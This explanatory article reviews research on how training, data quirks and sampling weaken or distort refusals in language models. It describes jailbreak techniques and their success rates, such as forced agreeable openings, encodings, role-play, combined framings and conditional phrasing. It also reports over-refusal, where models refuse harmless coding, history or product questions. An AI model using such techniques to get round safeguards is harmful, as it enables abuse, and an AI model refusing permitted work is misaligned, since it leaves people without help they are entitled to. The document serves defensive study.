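# How learned tendencies, training-data biases and sampling settings weaken refusals in language models

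## How does a model learn to refuse, and why are there gaps?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or malicious software. A jailbreak is an input or setting that makes the model fulfil such a request. Researchers usually report how often jailbreaks work as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive an answer a judge rates as harmful. The judge is a person or, more often, another language model. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

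A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates a recipe or a poem, and the refusal competes with everything else the model has learned to do. Programmers don't write refusals into the model as explicit rules, although many services run separate filters around it.

### From predicting text to declining requests

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product: p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂), and so on. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" nearly all of the probability and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. When a model refuses, the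 tokens that open an apology become likely, and once they are in the text, they make the rest of the refusal likely too. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities used in the draw, without changing the model itself.

Training sets these probabilities in stages. The details are secret for most commercial models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo 3 models, which are described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to give a higher probability to the actual next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, mostly from the web and scientific documents. Mid-training then uses a further 100 billion tokens to strengthen the model's mathematics, code and general knowledge. The result is a base model, which can continue almost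 any kind of text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which are refusals. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between answers. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. OLMo 3 then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers and training makes those that score well more likely.

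A model learns to refuse mainly from the examples and the pairs. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the model samples three answers to each harmful prompt. If the samples include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, they form a pair, with the refusal as the chosen answer and the unsafe answer as the rejected one. The training data also contain short harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones. Without them, almost all short task requests in the safety data would appear with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse because of the phrasing. The phrasing would then be a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right behaviour in the training data but is not the reason for it.

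Removing refusals from the training data changes the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. The model's developers had filtered safety-related queries and refusals out of the post-training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the effect of each training stage on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests. For the Instruct version, which has no visible reasoning trace, the rate was 3.0% after SFT, rose with DPO and was 3.9% after RL. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT and ended at 9.8%. The improvement on both benchmarks therefore came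 from imitating examples, and the later stages reversed part of it. Another language model labeled the answers, and only one answer was tested per prompt. The base model did not necessarily refuse the other 61% of SORRY-Bench requests, since a base model may wander off the subject. Ettinger and colleagues ran their own set of safety tests on the same size of model and found that scores changed little after SFT: 89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 at the end, where higher is safer.

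Some versions of OLMo 3 are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The version rewarded on a general mix of tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, a much higher rate than the base model's. The versions differ in both data and reward, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, but it does show that training a model to be useful does not automatically teach it to refuse.

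Pre-training also affects refusal behaviour. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), branches of one model went through identical SFT and DPO but ended up refusing differently because the last stretch of their pre-training had differed. The experiment did not identify the mechanism.

There is a mathematical reason to expect that preference training leaves something behind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model R on human comparisons of answers. They then adjust the assistant π to make the following quantity as large as possible:

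average of R(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting model π₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The exact solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(R(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. In an invented example, the starting model gives a harmful answer 40% of the time and a refusal 60% of the time, the refusal earns 2 points more reward, and β is 0.5. The odds of the harmful answer then shrink by a factor of about 55, and its probability drops to 1.2%. With a reward gap of 4 points it drops to about 0.02%, but no finite reward takes it to zero. In this formula, learning to refuse means shifting probabilities that the starting model already had. Real training only approximates the solution, and the formula doesn't settle how the model behaves on prompts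 unlike those in training.

### Who controls what

A person using a hosted chat service controls little besides the prompt. Customers who connect their own software to the service can usually also write the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and choose a few settings, often including the temperature and the token limit (the maximum number of tokens in one answer). The company that runs the service keeps the weights, the numbers produced by training, and decides which filters to run on prompts and answers.

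Anyone who downloads a model's open weights can drop the system prompt and the filters, sample as often and in whatever way they like, read and alter the model's internal activity, and train the model further. With OLMo 3, they can even retrain from an intermediate version.

The rate of unsafe answers measured through a company's interface reflects any filters the company runs as well as the model itself. Latif and colleagues found unsafe answers on 2.5% to 5.5% of requests for three commercial models accessed online, compared with 5.7% to 21.8% for small open models without reasoning and more than 50% for two very small reasoning models. The open models were tested without company filters, and Latif and colleagues point out that their users can't be relied on to add any.

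### Two explanations from 2023

A model that reliably refuses a plain request can still fulfil the same request in another form. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for this, and later studies still start from them.

One cause of these gaps is called competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these against each other. For example, a prompt may make a harmful request and ask the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. The model complies with the second instruction because it is harmless on its own, and training penalises refusing such instructions. In pre-training text, a refusal rarely follows an agreeable opening, so the model is now more likely to give the forbidden answer than to refuse. The effect is especially strong where safety training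 has mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer, which researchers call shallow alignment.

In mismatched generalisation, a model has abilities that its safety training did not cover, because pre-training includes far more kinds of text. It may be able to follow instructions in a rare language or a computer encoding, although every refusal in its training data answered a request in ordinary prose. It then responds to a harmful request in that language or encoding as it would to any other request.

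To test the two ideas, Wei and colleagues built attacks based on them and ran these against GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacker could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or control over the system prompt. The researchers used 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models, so the companies had had the opportunity to cover them in safety training. They also used a larger set of 317 requests that GPT-4 had generated and that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The researchers labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, on-topic or unclear, and did not grade whether on-topic answers were correct.

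| What the attack relies on (32 requests) | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Following an instruction to open agreeably | 22% | 0% |
| The same with a neutral greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Following rules that exclude the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules turned into their opposite | 0% | 0% |
| Reading and writing an encoding | 34% | 38% |
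| A role-play popular on a public website | 75% | 0% |
| Several attacks of both kinds combined | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

The evidence for competing objectives comes from comparing the paired rows. An instruction to open with a greeting has the same form as an instruction to open with agreement but has little effect, so the content of the opening must matter, not just the presence of an extra instruction. The numbers are small, however. Out of 32 requests, the agreement instruction succeeded on seven (22%) and the greeting instruction on two (6%). On the larger set, the combined attack still succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-4 and 87% of requests to Claude.

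The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing models. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand the encoded requests, so 91% of its answers were unclear and 3% were harmful. GPT-4's greater ability opened a gap that the weaker model did not have. It could read the requests, and it answered about a third of them even though it would have refused them in plain English.

The role-play attacks all failed against Claude, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But the training also made Claude refuse a harmless request with the same role-play framing, and it did nothing to stop the other attacks.

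Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not close the gaps. Competing objectives persist at any size because they come from what training optimises. For example, the RLHF objective behind InstructGPT, on which OpenAI based GPT-4, penalises moving away from the base model, which creates a trade-off between safety and plausible continuation. Scaling does not fix mismatched generalisation either, because safety training has to cover every new ability. Wei and colleagues called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they guard, and suggested that developers might have to start working on safety during pre-training.

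The percentages describe three models from the spring of 2023 and do not show how often an attack works on a system of 2026. The evidence for the explanations was also weaker than the evidence that the attacks worked. The strongest attacks exploited both tendencies at once, so their success does not separate the effects of the two. Because OpenAI and Anthropic published neither weights nor training data, Wei and colleagues could offer only indirect support for a claim about training. They acknowledged this and asked for replications on open models.

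### Competing objectives in an open model

Such a replication now exists for one behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, refused certain harmful requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They sampled 100 answers to each of 120 real prompts of this form. The model hardly ever complied after SFT, but it complied 7.6% of the time after DPO. It still refused nearly all of the requests after DPO when the formatting instruction was left out.

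Xiao and Aranguri traced the change to the preference data. The developers of OLMo 2 had collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them, and in some pairs GPT-4o had rated a compliant answer to a harmful request above a refusal. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 pairs by how closely the change each one encouraged in the model's internal activity matched the unwanted behaviour. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of that behaviour to 2.9%, and retraining with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in those pairs cut it to 1.7%. Removing 30,000 random pairs left the rate at 6.7%. Swapping the answers in random pairs lowered it to 5.0%, so part of the effect of swapping did not depend on which pairs were selected.

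This is better evidence than anything available in 2023, because it comes from changing the training and observing the result. It supports the idea that instruction-following can outweigh refusal. It also suggests that the data is part of the cause. Wei and colleagues had attributed competing objectives to the training objective rather than the dataset, but here repairing the data removed most of the failure while the objective stayed the same. The repair also raised over-refusal on a standard test from 6.8% to 9.2% with removal and to 11.2% with swapping. The evidence covers only one behaviour in one family of models.

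Measurements of a model's internal activity offer another way to separate the two explanations. If a harmful request succeeds because of competing objectives, the signal for harmfulness should remain while the signal for refusal weakens. If it succeeds because safety training never covered that form of request, the harmfulness signal might not appear at all. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found both patterns. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, while persuasive rewording sometimes flipped the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) also found the two signals to be distinct in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found the same structure in five model families. Linking these findings to the two explanations is an inference, though a natural one. A signal that tracks harmfulness also does not prove that the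 model's answer depends on it.

### Mismatched generalisation after 2023

The observation behind mismatched generalisation has held up well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists as an unsolved problem that safeguards fail in languages uncommon in the training data. Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles and tested them on 17 configurations of open models. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those rewritten in the style that worked best against it. The 91.5% figure is a worst case selected after testing, not an estimate of everyday use. They also repeat the caution that a low rate on encoded requests may show only that the model could not read them, which fits GPT-3.5 Turbo's unclear answers.

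Safety generalises less well than ability, possibly because models get less safety training, or because safe behaviour is harder to carry over to new cases even with equal training. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) had models imitate either a safe teacher or an unsafe one in steering a simulated quadcopter and in customer-management work. The students copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks the students of the safe teacher did considerably worse. The experiment involved no attacker and did not test refusal, so it supports the second explanation only by analogy. If the result carries over to refusal, adding refusal examples in proportion to a model's abilities would not be enough.

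Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, claim direct support for mismatched generalisation in a newer model, gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's training for this open-weight model included explicit reasoning about safety and a ranking of whose instructions take precedence. The researchers combined three well-known ways of framing a request, hypothesising that the model had learned to resist each one but not the combination. They report that the attack success rate rose from 14.3% with a single framing to 71.4% with all three.

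The percentages are less precise than they look because the published breakdown counts categories of harm, not individual prompts. The test had 70 prompts in seven categories, so 14.3% is one category and 71.4% is five. The breakdown gives a result for only one of the three elements on its own. Shida and colleagues attribute the effect to saturation, in which tasks use up the model's capacity to reason about safety. They did not measure this load or test whether an equally demanding but harmless addition would have the same effect. Their figures also fit the explanation poorly, since one pair of elements did exactly as well as all three. The effect could equally well come from competing objectives, with the framing making a harmful answer look like part of a legitimate task. The study provides modest evidence that combinations still beat single attacks on a model with newer kinds of safety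 training, as they did in 2023. It does not compare training stages or test other models, so the limits of reinforcement learning in its title remain a conjecture.

### Jailbreaks as alignment in reverse

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares jailbreaking to a method developers use to steer a finished model without retraining it, in which they sample N candidates and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. An attacker who tries N variations of a prompt is doing the same with the reward reversed. The attacker's objective is the RLHF formula given earlier, applied to prompts instead of answers. The paper proves that this search falls short of the best possible attacker by at most KL/(N − 1), where KL now measures how far the best attacker's distribution of prompts is from that of the model that writes the variations. The shortfall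 therefore shrinks towards zero as the attacker makes more attempts, but the number needed depends on the KL term, which can be very large.

The paper also defines a quantity that is more interesting for defenders, the Safety-Net, which is the difference between the harmfulness scores of a fully unsafe model and a safety-trained model when an attacker optimises against the latter. A wide gap means that safety training still limits harmful output under attack. The gap cannot be measured directly, so the paper derives an upper bound from the largest and smallest differences between an unsafe and a safe reward. It estimates that bound from how much ten variations of each request change the probability of an agreeable first word.

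Among the models tested, those with higher estimates generally had lower attack success rates. Llama 2 7B had a high estimate and resisted attacks well, while Falcon-7B had a low estimate and resisted poorly. Pythia-7B was an exception, with a rather high estimate but little resistance. This can happen because the estimate is an upper bound on the margin. A low estimate guarantees that the margin is small, but a model with a high estimate can still have a small margin.

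The choice of targets also weakens the tests. Most were small models from 2023. *TuCo* (2025), a study of what fine-tuning contributes to answers, reports that two of the main ones, Mistral and Vicuna, were fine-tuned only to follow instructions. A successful attack on a model that had no safety training of its own is weak evidence about why safety training fails. On more recent models, with up to 100 variations per request, the attack succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama 3.3 70B and 37% of requests to GPT-4.1. The scoring looked for telltale phrases in roughly the first 30 tokens of an answer, a crude method that can count a harmless reply as a success.

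The framework is useful for explaining competing objectives because it puts attack and defence in the same formula and makes resistance a matter of degree. The formula does not distinguish inputs that safety training covered from inputs that it did not, so it does not explain mismatched generalisation.

### Starting earlier

Wei and colleagues had suggested starting safety training during pre-training. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Mid-Training* that most developers still add it afterwards. The researchers trained Qwen3 base models on about 200 million tokens of safety material between pre-training and post-training. The material treats harmful requests and ordinary problems in the same format, covering what the user wants, what knowledge applies and what would follow from an answer. The average attack success rate fell from 30.4% to 8.4% in the model with 1.7 billion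 parameters, from 34.1% to 6.6% at 4 billion and from 25.4% to 4.9% at 8 billion. Most of the gain survived later fine-tuning on general data without safety examples, which tends to weaken refusals in ordinary models.

Scores on general tasks also rose, which is evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation from 2023, that a trade-off between safety and ability is unavoidable. The experiment does not yet resolve the argument about scale, because the models are small. The training prompts also included jailbreak attempts, some labelled by strategy, so the results show what wider coverage can do but not how far the refusals extend beyond that coverage.

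## How do accidental patterns in training data change what is refused?

Developers assemble post-training data from many collections, such as coding tasks, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests. Different people often write these collections, so they differ in ways that nobody planned. For example, the coding prompts may use more formal words than the rest, or nearly all of the harmful requests may be commands.

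A model can learn accidental patterns in its training data as spurious correlations, which can make it refuse harmless requests or fulfil harmful ones. If refusals in the data correlate with financial vocabulary, the model may refuse a harmless request about invoices. If they correlate with commands, it may fulfil a harmful request phrased in another grammatical form, which is an example of mismatched generalisation.

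### Behaviour in the wrong place

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training data as a set of chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The examples in a chunk show the intended behaviour but rarely show where it should stop. The model has to infer the boundary from the chunk's prompts, and may rely on a feature unrelated to the chunk's purpose.

In Murray and colleagues' simplest example, a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, "Is 5+8=13?" The model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It evidently had the sum right, so something in the prompt must have triggered a habit of contradicting the user. In 20 attempts at each question, the model always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never answered no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The researchers tried dozens of versions and found no clear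 rule of syntax or formatting that explained which wordings triggered the habit.

Accidental patterns in training data may also make models refuse harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary programming function for buying vouchers, modelled on an existing one that listed invoices, and warned that the request was probably illegal. GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate educational question about the Holocaust, and Haiku 4.5 refused to go into detail about semiconductor manufacturing. These requests share words or subjects with requests that a model should refuse. The link to training data is an inference, because the companies don't publish their data.

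### How SURF finds misplaced behaviour

Users normally discover such errors by accident after a model is released. Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to look for them beforehand. SURF only needs to send prompts and read answers, so it also works on commercial models.

The researcher starts with a rubric that describes the fault, such as refusing a harmless request. SURF also needs a set of prompt attributes, short descriptions like "the query is in Russian" or "the query is about cars". In each round, it repeatedly draws up to five attributes at random and has a language model write a prompt that fits all of them, typically producing 360 prompts. The model under test answers the prompts, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure that a user would find unwarranted.

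SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far and uses them to decide which attributes to draw more often. The weight of an attribute a is

w(a) = the sum of the scores of all kept prompts that have attribute a

In an invented example, the tool has kept three prompts, with scores of 90, 80 and 20. The first two mention money and the third is in Dutch. "Mentions money" has a weight of 170 (90 + 80) and "is in Dutch" a weight of 20, so if these were the only attributes, the next round would draw "mentions money" 89% of the time. The search gradually concentrates on combinations that produce the fault. Because a single search tends to settle on one kind of prompt, the researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel, for up to 20 rounds each, and took the best results overall.

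The final set had 75 prompts for each model and fault. When SURF searched for refusals of harmless requests, all 75 results were genuine violations for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini. The share was 97% for the open model Tülu 3, 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Unwarranted contradiction of the user was less common overall, ranging from 9% for Opus 4.5 to 85% for Tülu 3. Misplaced mathematics was rare in every model except Grok, where it reached 24%.

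A figure of 100% means that a search designed to find unwarranted refusals could fill its list with them, not that the model refuses all, or even many, harmless requests. A low figure doesn't prove that a model rarely over-refuses, because the search may have worked less well on it. Opus 4.5's figure may also be lower because Murray and colleagues used it to help score answers, and a model may find its own refusals reasonable. They also took the attributes from Tülu 3's training prompts, which may have made the search more effective on that model than on others.

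The faults usually persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. They took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every rewording. Except in the mathematics search, the fault generally recurred in tens of percent of the answers, only slightly less often than with the original wording. The researchers ran these tests through the developers' programming interfaces without a system prompt. When they added the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, the faults became much rarer but did not disappear. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own app should therefore see fewer faults than the main tests suggest.

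### How TURF traces an answer back to the data

SURF can show that a behaviour is unintended but not where the model learned it. Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), to find the source, which requires access to the training data. They applied it to Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with all of its post-training data.

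Before any tracing, a language model describes each training prompt with ten attributes and each training answer with ten more. The tool converts these attributes into lists of numbers, which are close together when the attributes have similar meanings. It then groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. For example, "informal tone" and "casual register" end up in the same cluster.

TURF then starts from one faulty answer. A first judge lists ten attributes of the answer without seeing the rubric, because a judge that has seen it tends to write something unhelpful like "didn't follow instructions". A second judge sees the rubric and picks the three most responsible for the violation. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data and counts how many of the corresponding prompts fall into each cluster. The suspected trigger is the attribute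 of the original prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code in reply to language questions that used formal vocabulary. TURF matched the code-filled answers to training prompts with "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" in 831 of 1,000 cases. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single collection of coding tasks.

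TURF doesn't correct this count for how common a feature is in the data as a whole, so a widespread feature can score highly without being a trigger. The method identifies possible triggers, and confirming one requires retraining the model on different data.

Searching the training data for a word can sometimes show why a model refuses harmless questions. Tülu 3 refused various harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Its training data contained several refusals to give technical details of that phone, apparently as examples of protecting confidential information, although the phone had been on sale for years by the time Meta collected the data for Llama 3.1. The model had learned to refuse questions that mentioned the phone, rather than requests for confidential information.

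### 250 questions about inventions

The clearest case of cause and effect in *Chunky Post-Training* involves a model contradicting users, which is not strictly refusal. CoCoNot, one of Tülu 3's training collections, contains about 11,000 prompts intended to make the model push back against users and reject false premises. About 250 ask when someone invented something they did not invent. For example, one asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answer begins by saying that he didn't.

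After training, Tülu 3 also rejected true attributions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it. Questions of this form usually had a false premise in the training data, so the model could learn to deny the claim without checking it. These questions made up only 250 of the roughly 940,000 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples.

Murray and colleagues then trained a series of models with different numbers of these false-premise questions. In some runs they also added questions about true inventions, with correct answers. Removing false-premise questions made the models reject true facts less often, and so did adding questions about true inventions. Every model still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time, so the changes did little damage to the intended skill.

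Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot in another set of runs lowered the general rate of contradiction, so the 250 questions were not the only cause. The thousands of other examples of disagreement had made the model more likely to contradict, and the invention questions supplied a cue for when to do so. A developer who checked each group of examples separately could easily have missed the combined effect.

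Tülu 3 often ends two-part mathematics answers with the harmless phrase "I hope it is correct", which appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples. When the researchers removed the phrase from the data and retrained the model, it never used the phrase. The habit therefore came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not pre-training.

Later training did not reliably remove such habits. Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, and found that some habits grew stronger and others weaker, with no pattern that predicted which. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all showed the effects, the smallest most consistently. TURF covers only SFT data, but preference data can also cause faults. Xiao and Aranguri traced one to DPO pairs.

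### Harmless words that trigger refusals

Safety training can create the same kind of accident because harmful requests contain many harmless parts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake customer testimonial. The dishonest purpose is the reason to refuse, but the request also contains the phrase "can you help me" and a plan to make a video. A model trained to refuse the whole request may come to associate refusal with these harmless parts too, which the paper calls refusal triggers.

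To test this, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests, removing the harm and keeping everything else. A request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them "legally and securely". The researchers then trained models to refuse the original requests and tested those models on the harmless versions. A Llama 3 model whose refusals had previously been removed rejected 3.6% of the harmless versions before training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

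That 100% refusal rate is weak evidence, because a model trained only on refusals will refuse almost anything. It also refused 96% of versions that GPT-4o had rewritten until they bore little resemblance to the originals. A more useful test added ordinary requests with normal answers to the training data and gave them 80% of the weight. The model then refused 71% of the closest harmless versions and 45% of the most distant ones. The explanation predicts this decline as requests become less similar to the training data.

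According to *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), earlier research behind XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe, attributes over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react to certain words rather than to what the sentence means. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how strongly individual words push a model towards refusal. Some words make refusal less likely, even when the user only adds one to an otherwise unchanged request.

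The wording of the training answers also affects what a model refuses. Many of these answers open with the same stock apology. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on such answers with versions trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful. The models trained with the stock apology refused more harmless requests. A fixed opening that didn't mention safety also raised the rate of false refusals. Varying the phrasing lowered the rate, but not as much as leaving out the refusal statement. Repetition itself therefore seems to strengthen the link between surface cues and refusal.

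### Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

The grammar of a prompt can also be a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, sequences of parts of speech that occur frequently in training data. "Where is Paris located?" follows the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If this pattern appears mostly in geography questions during training, a model may learn to answer with a country whenever a prompt follows it.

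The researchers tested this by changing either the meaning or the pattern of a prompt. They used five versions:

- Exact, the wording used in training: "Where is Paris located?"
- Synonym, with the same pattern and meaning: "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- Antonym, with the same pattern but a broken or reversed meaning: "Where is Paris undefined?"
- Disfluent, with the same pattern filled with random words: "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
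- Paraphrase, with the same meaning but a different pattern: "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

A model that answers from the meaning of the question should give "France" for the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions. If it also does so for the antonym and disfluent versions, it is relying on something other than meaning. It may have memorised the pair, since "Paris" and "France" often occur together. To rule that out, Shaib and colleagues also put the same names into patterns from other subject areas, or domains, where a model that had only memorised the pair would still answer correctly.

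The researchers built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, covering relations such as the country of a place or the genre of a work. Each relation had its own sentence pattern, and the sentences avoided giveaway phrases such as "is located in". The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on these examples. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned models completed a pair correctly.

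| OLMo 2 model and sentence pattern | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, own domain | 93% | 91% | 90% | 24% | 53% |
| 1 billion, another domain | 42% | 40% | 41% | 25% | 44% |
| 7 billion, own domain | 92% | 91% | 90% | 22% | 75% |
| 7 billion, another domain | 51% | 43% | 49% | 27% | 63% |
| 13 billion, own domain | 94% | 93% | 93% | 13% | 84% |
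| 13 billion, another domain | 40% | 42% | 56% | 24% | 50% |

Within the familiar domain, the models gave the expected answer about as often when the sentence had lost its meaning or had it reversed (the antonym column) as when it made sense. When the pattern came from another domain, accuracy on the exact wording fell by 41 to 54 percentage points, and the largest model did no better than the smallest.

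The models still relied partly on meaning, since they answered many paraphrases correctly, and the larger ones did so more often. They failed on most of the disfluent sentences, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is not typical. The experiment deliberately gave each domain a single pattern, so it shows that a model can learn such a correlation but not how often ordinary training produces one.

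Shaib and colleagues looked for the effect in finished models using tasks from FlanV2, a widely used instruction dataset. In a task that asks for the sentiment of a short message, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on the synonym version fell from 85% in its own domain to 48% in others, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%. Part of this drop comes from the method. The researchers counted a pattern as belonging to the model's own domain if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and as foreign if it had not. Patterns that were harder for the model would therefore count as foreign. OLMo-2-7B was also the only tested model that they knew had trained on these tasks, and they call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative.

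### Do sentence patterns also switch off refusals?

The data for reasoning exercises contain no refusals. If a model associates the pattern of these exercises with answering, adding text with that pattern to a harmful request might make the model less likely to refuse. Shaib and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with 1,000 harmful requests from a public dataset. They added text from reasoning or mathematics exercises before or after each request, in the same five versions as before. Without the added text, the model refused 40% of the requests.

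| Version of the added text | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonym | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |
| Disfluent | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |

The exact reasoning text cut the refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%, and nine of the ten reasoning conditions lowered it. The mathematics text raised the refusal rate in eight of ten conditions, to as much as 78.5%. A summary row in the published table marks two of these increases with downward arrows, which makes the mathematics text look like a second successful attack.

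The figures are only weak evidence that grammar caused the drop. The synonym version has the same grammatical pattern as the exact version, but its refusal rate was 35.7%, close to the baseline, so the particular words, or the task they set, must have mattered too. The added text is itself an instruction, so it may have lowered the refusal rate by giving the model a competing task.

Shaib and colleagues measured refusals rather than harm. A model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer or misunderstand the request. The paper includes several answers with harmful content but doesn't report how often they occurred. There is even less evidence for closed models. According to the abstract, the method bypassed refusals in GPT-4o, but the case study covers GPT-4o-mini and gives only one example, a question about how to do badly in a job interview. The models date from 2024, and the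 study did not cover reasoning models.

### Commands, questions and conditionals

The closest follow-up from 2026, *Mood Matters*, is a new experiment, not a replication. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals depend on the grammatical form of the request. They took 100 harmful commands and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other forms, including statements, conditionals and questions in different tenses. For example, "Explain how bread rises" and "How does bread rise?" ask for the same thing in different forms. Nothing else was added to the requests, so a competing instruction cannot explain the results.

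They tested 16 open models from eight families and counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten answers was harmful. Conditionals were the least safe form for every model. The increase in attack success over commands ranged from 15 percentage points for the largest Tülu 3 model tested to 71 points for Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model from 2025. In three of the families, the larger model had the bigger increase.

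Measuring over ten attempts makes the effect look larger than it would in a single conversation. For the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, the increase was 60 points with ten attempts and 24 points with a single greedily decoded answer. The judge probably did not inflate these figures. Klerings and colleagues checked 120 of its labels by hand and disagreed with ten, and in nine of those the judge had recorded a refusal where they saw compliance.

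The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. A simple classifier that used their internal activity was right about 70% of the time across grammatical forms, including those where refusals failed, though this is a rough measure. This makes it harder to use internal signals to distinguish competing objectives from mismatched generalisation. A model can apparently detect harm in an unfamiliar kind of request and still fail to refuse, because its training has also tied refusal to something else.

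The researchers searched inside the small Gemma 2 model for features that respond to grammar and also influence refusal. One of these features was active on commands. When they amplified it, the model refused every harmful request that it had previously answered in another form. Amplifying randomly chosen features did this in only 18% of cases. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the previously answered harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

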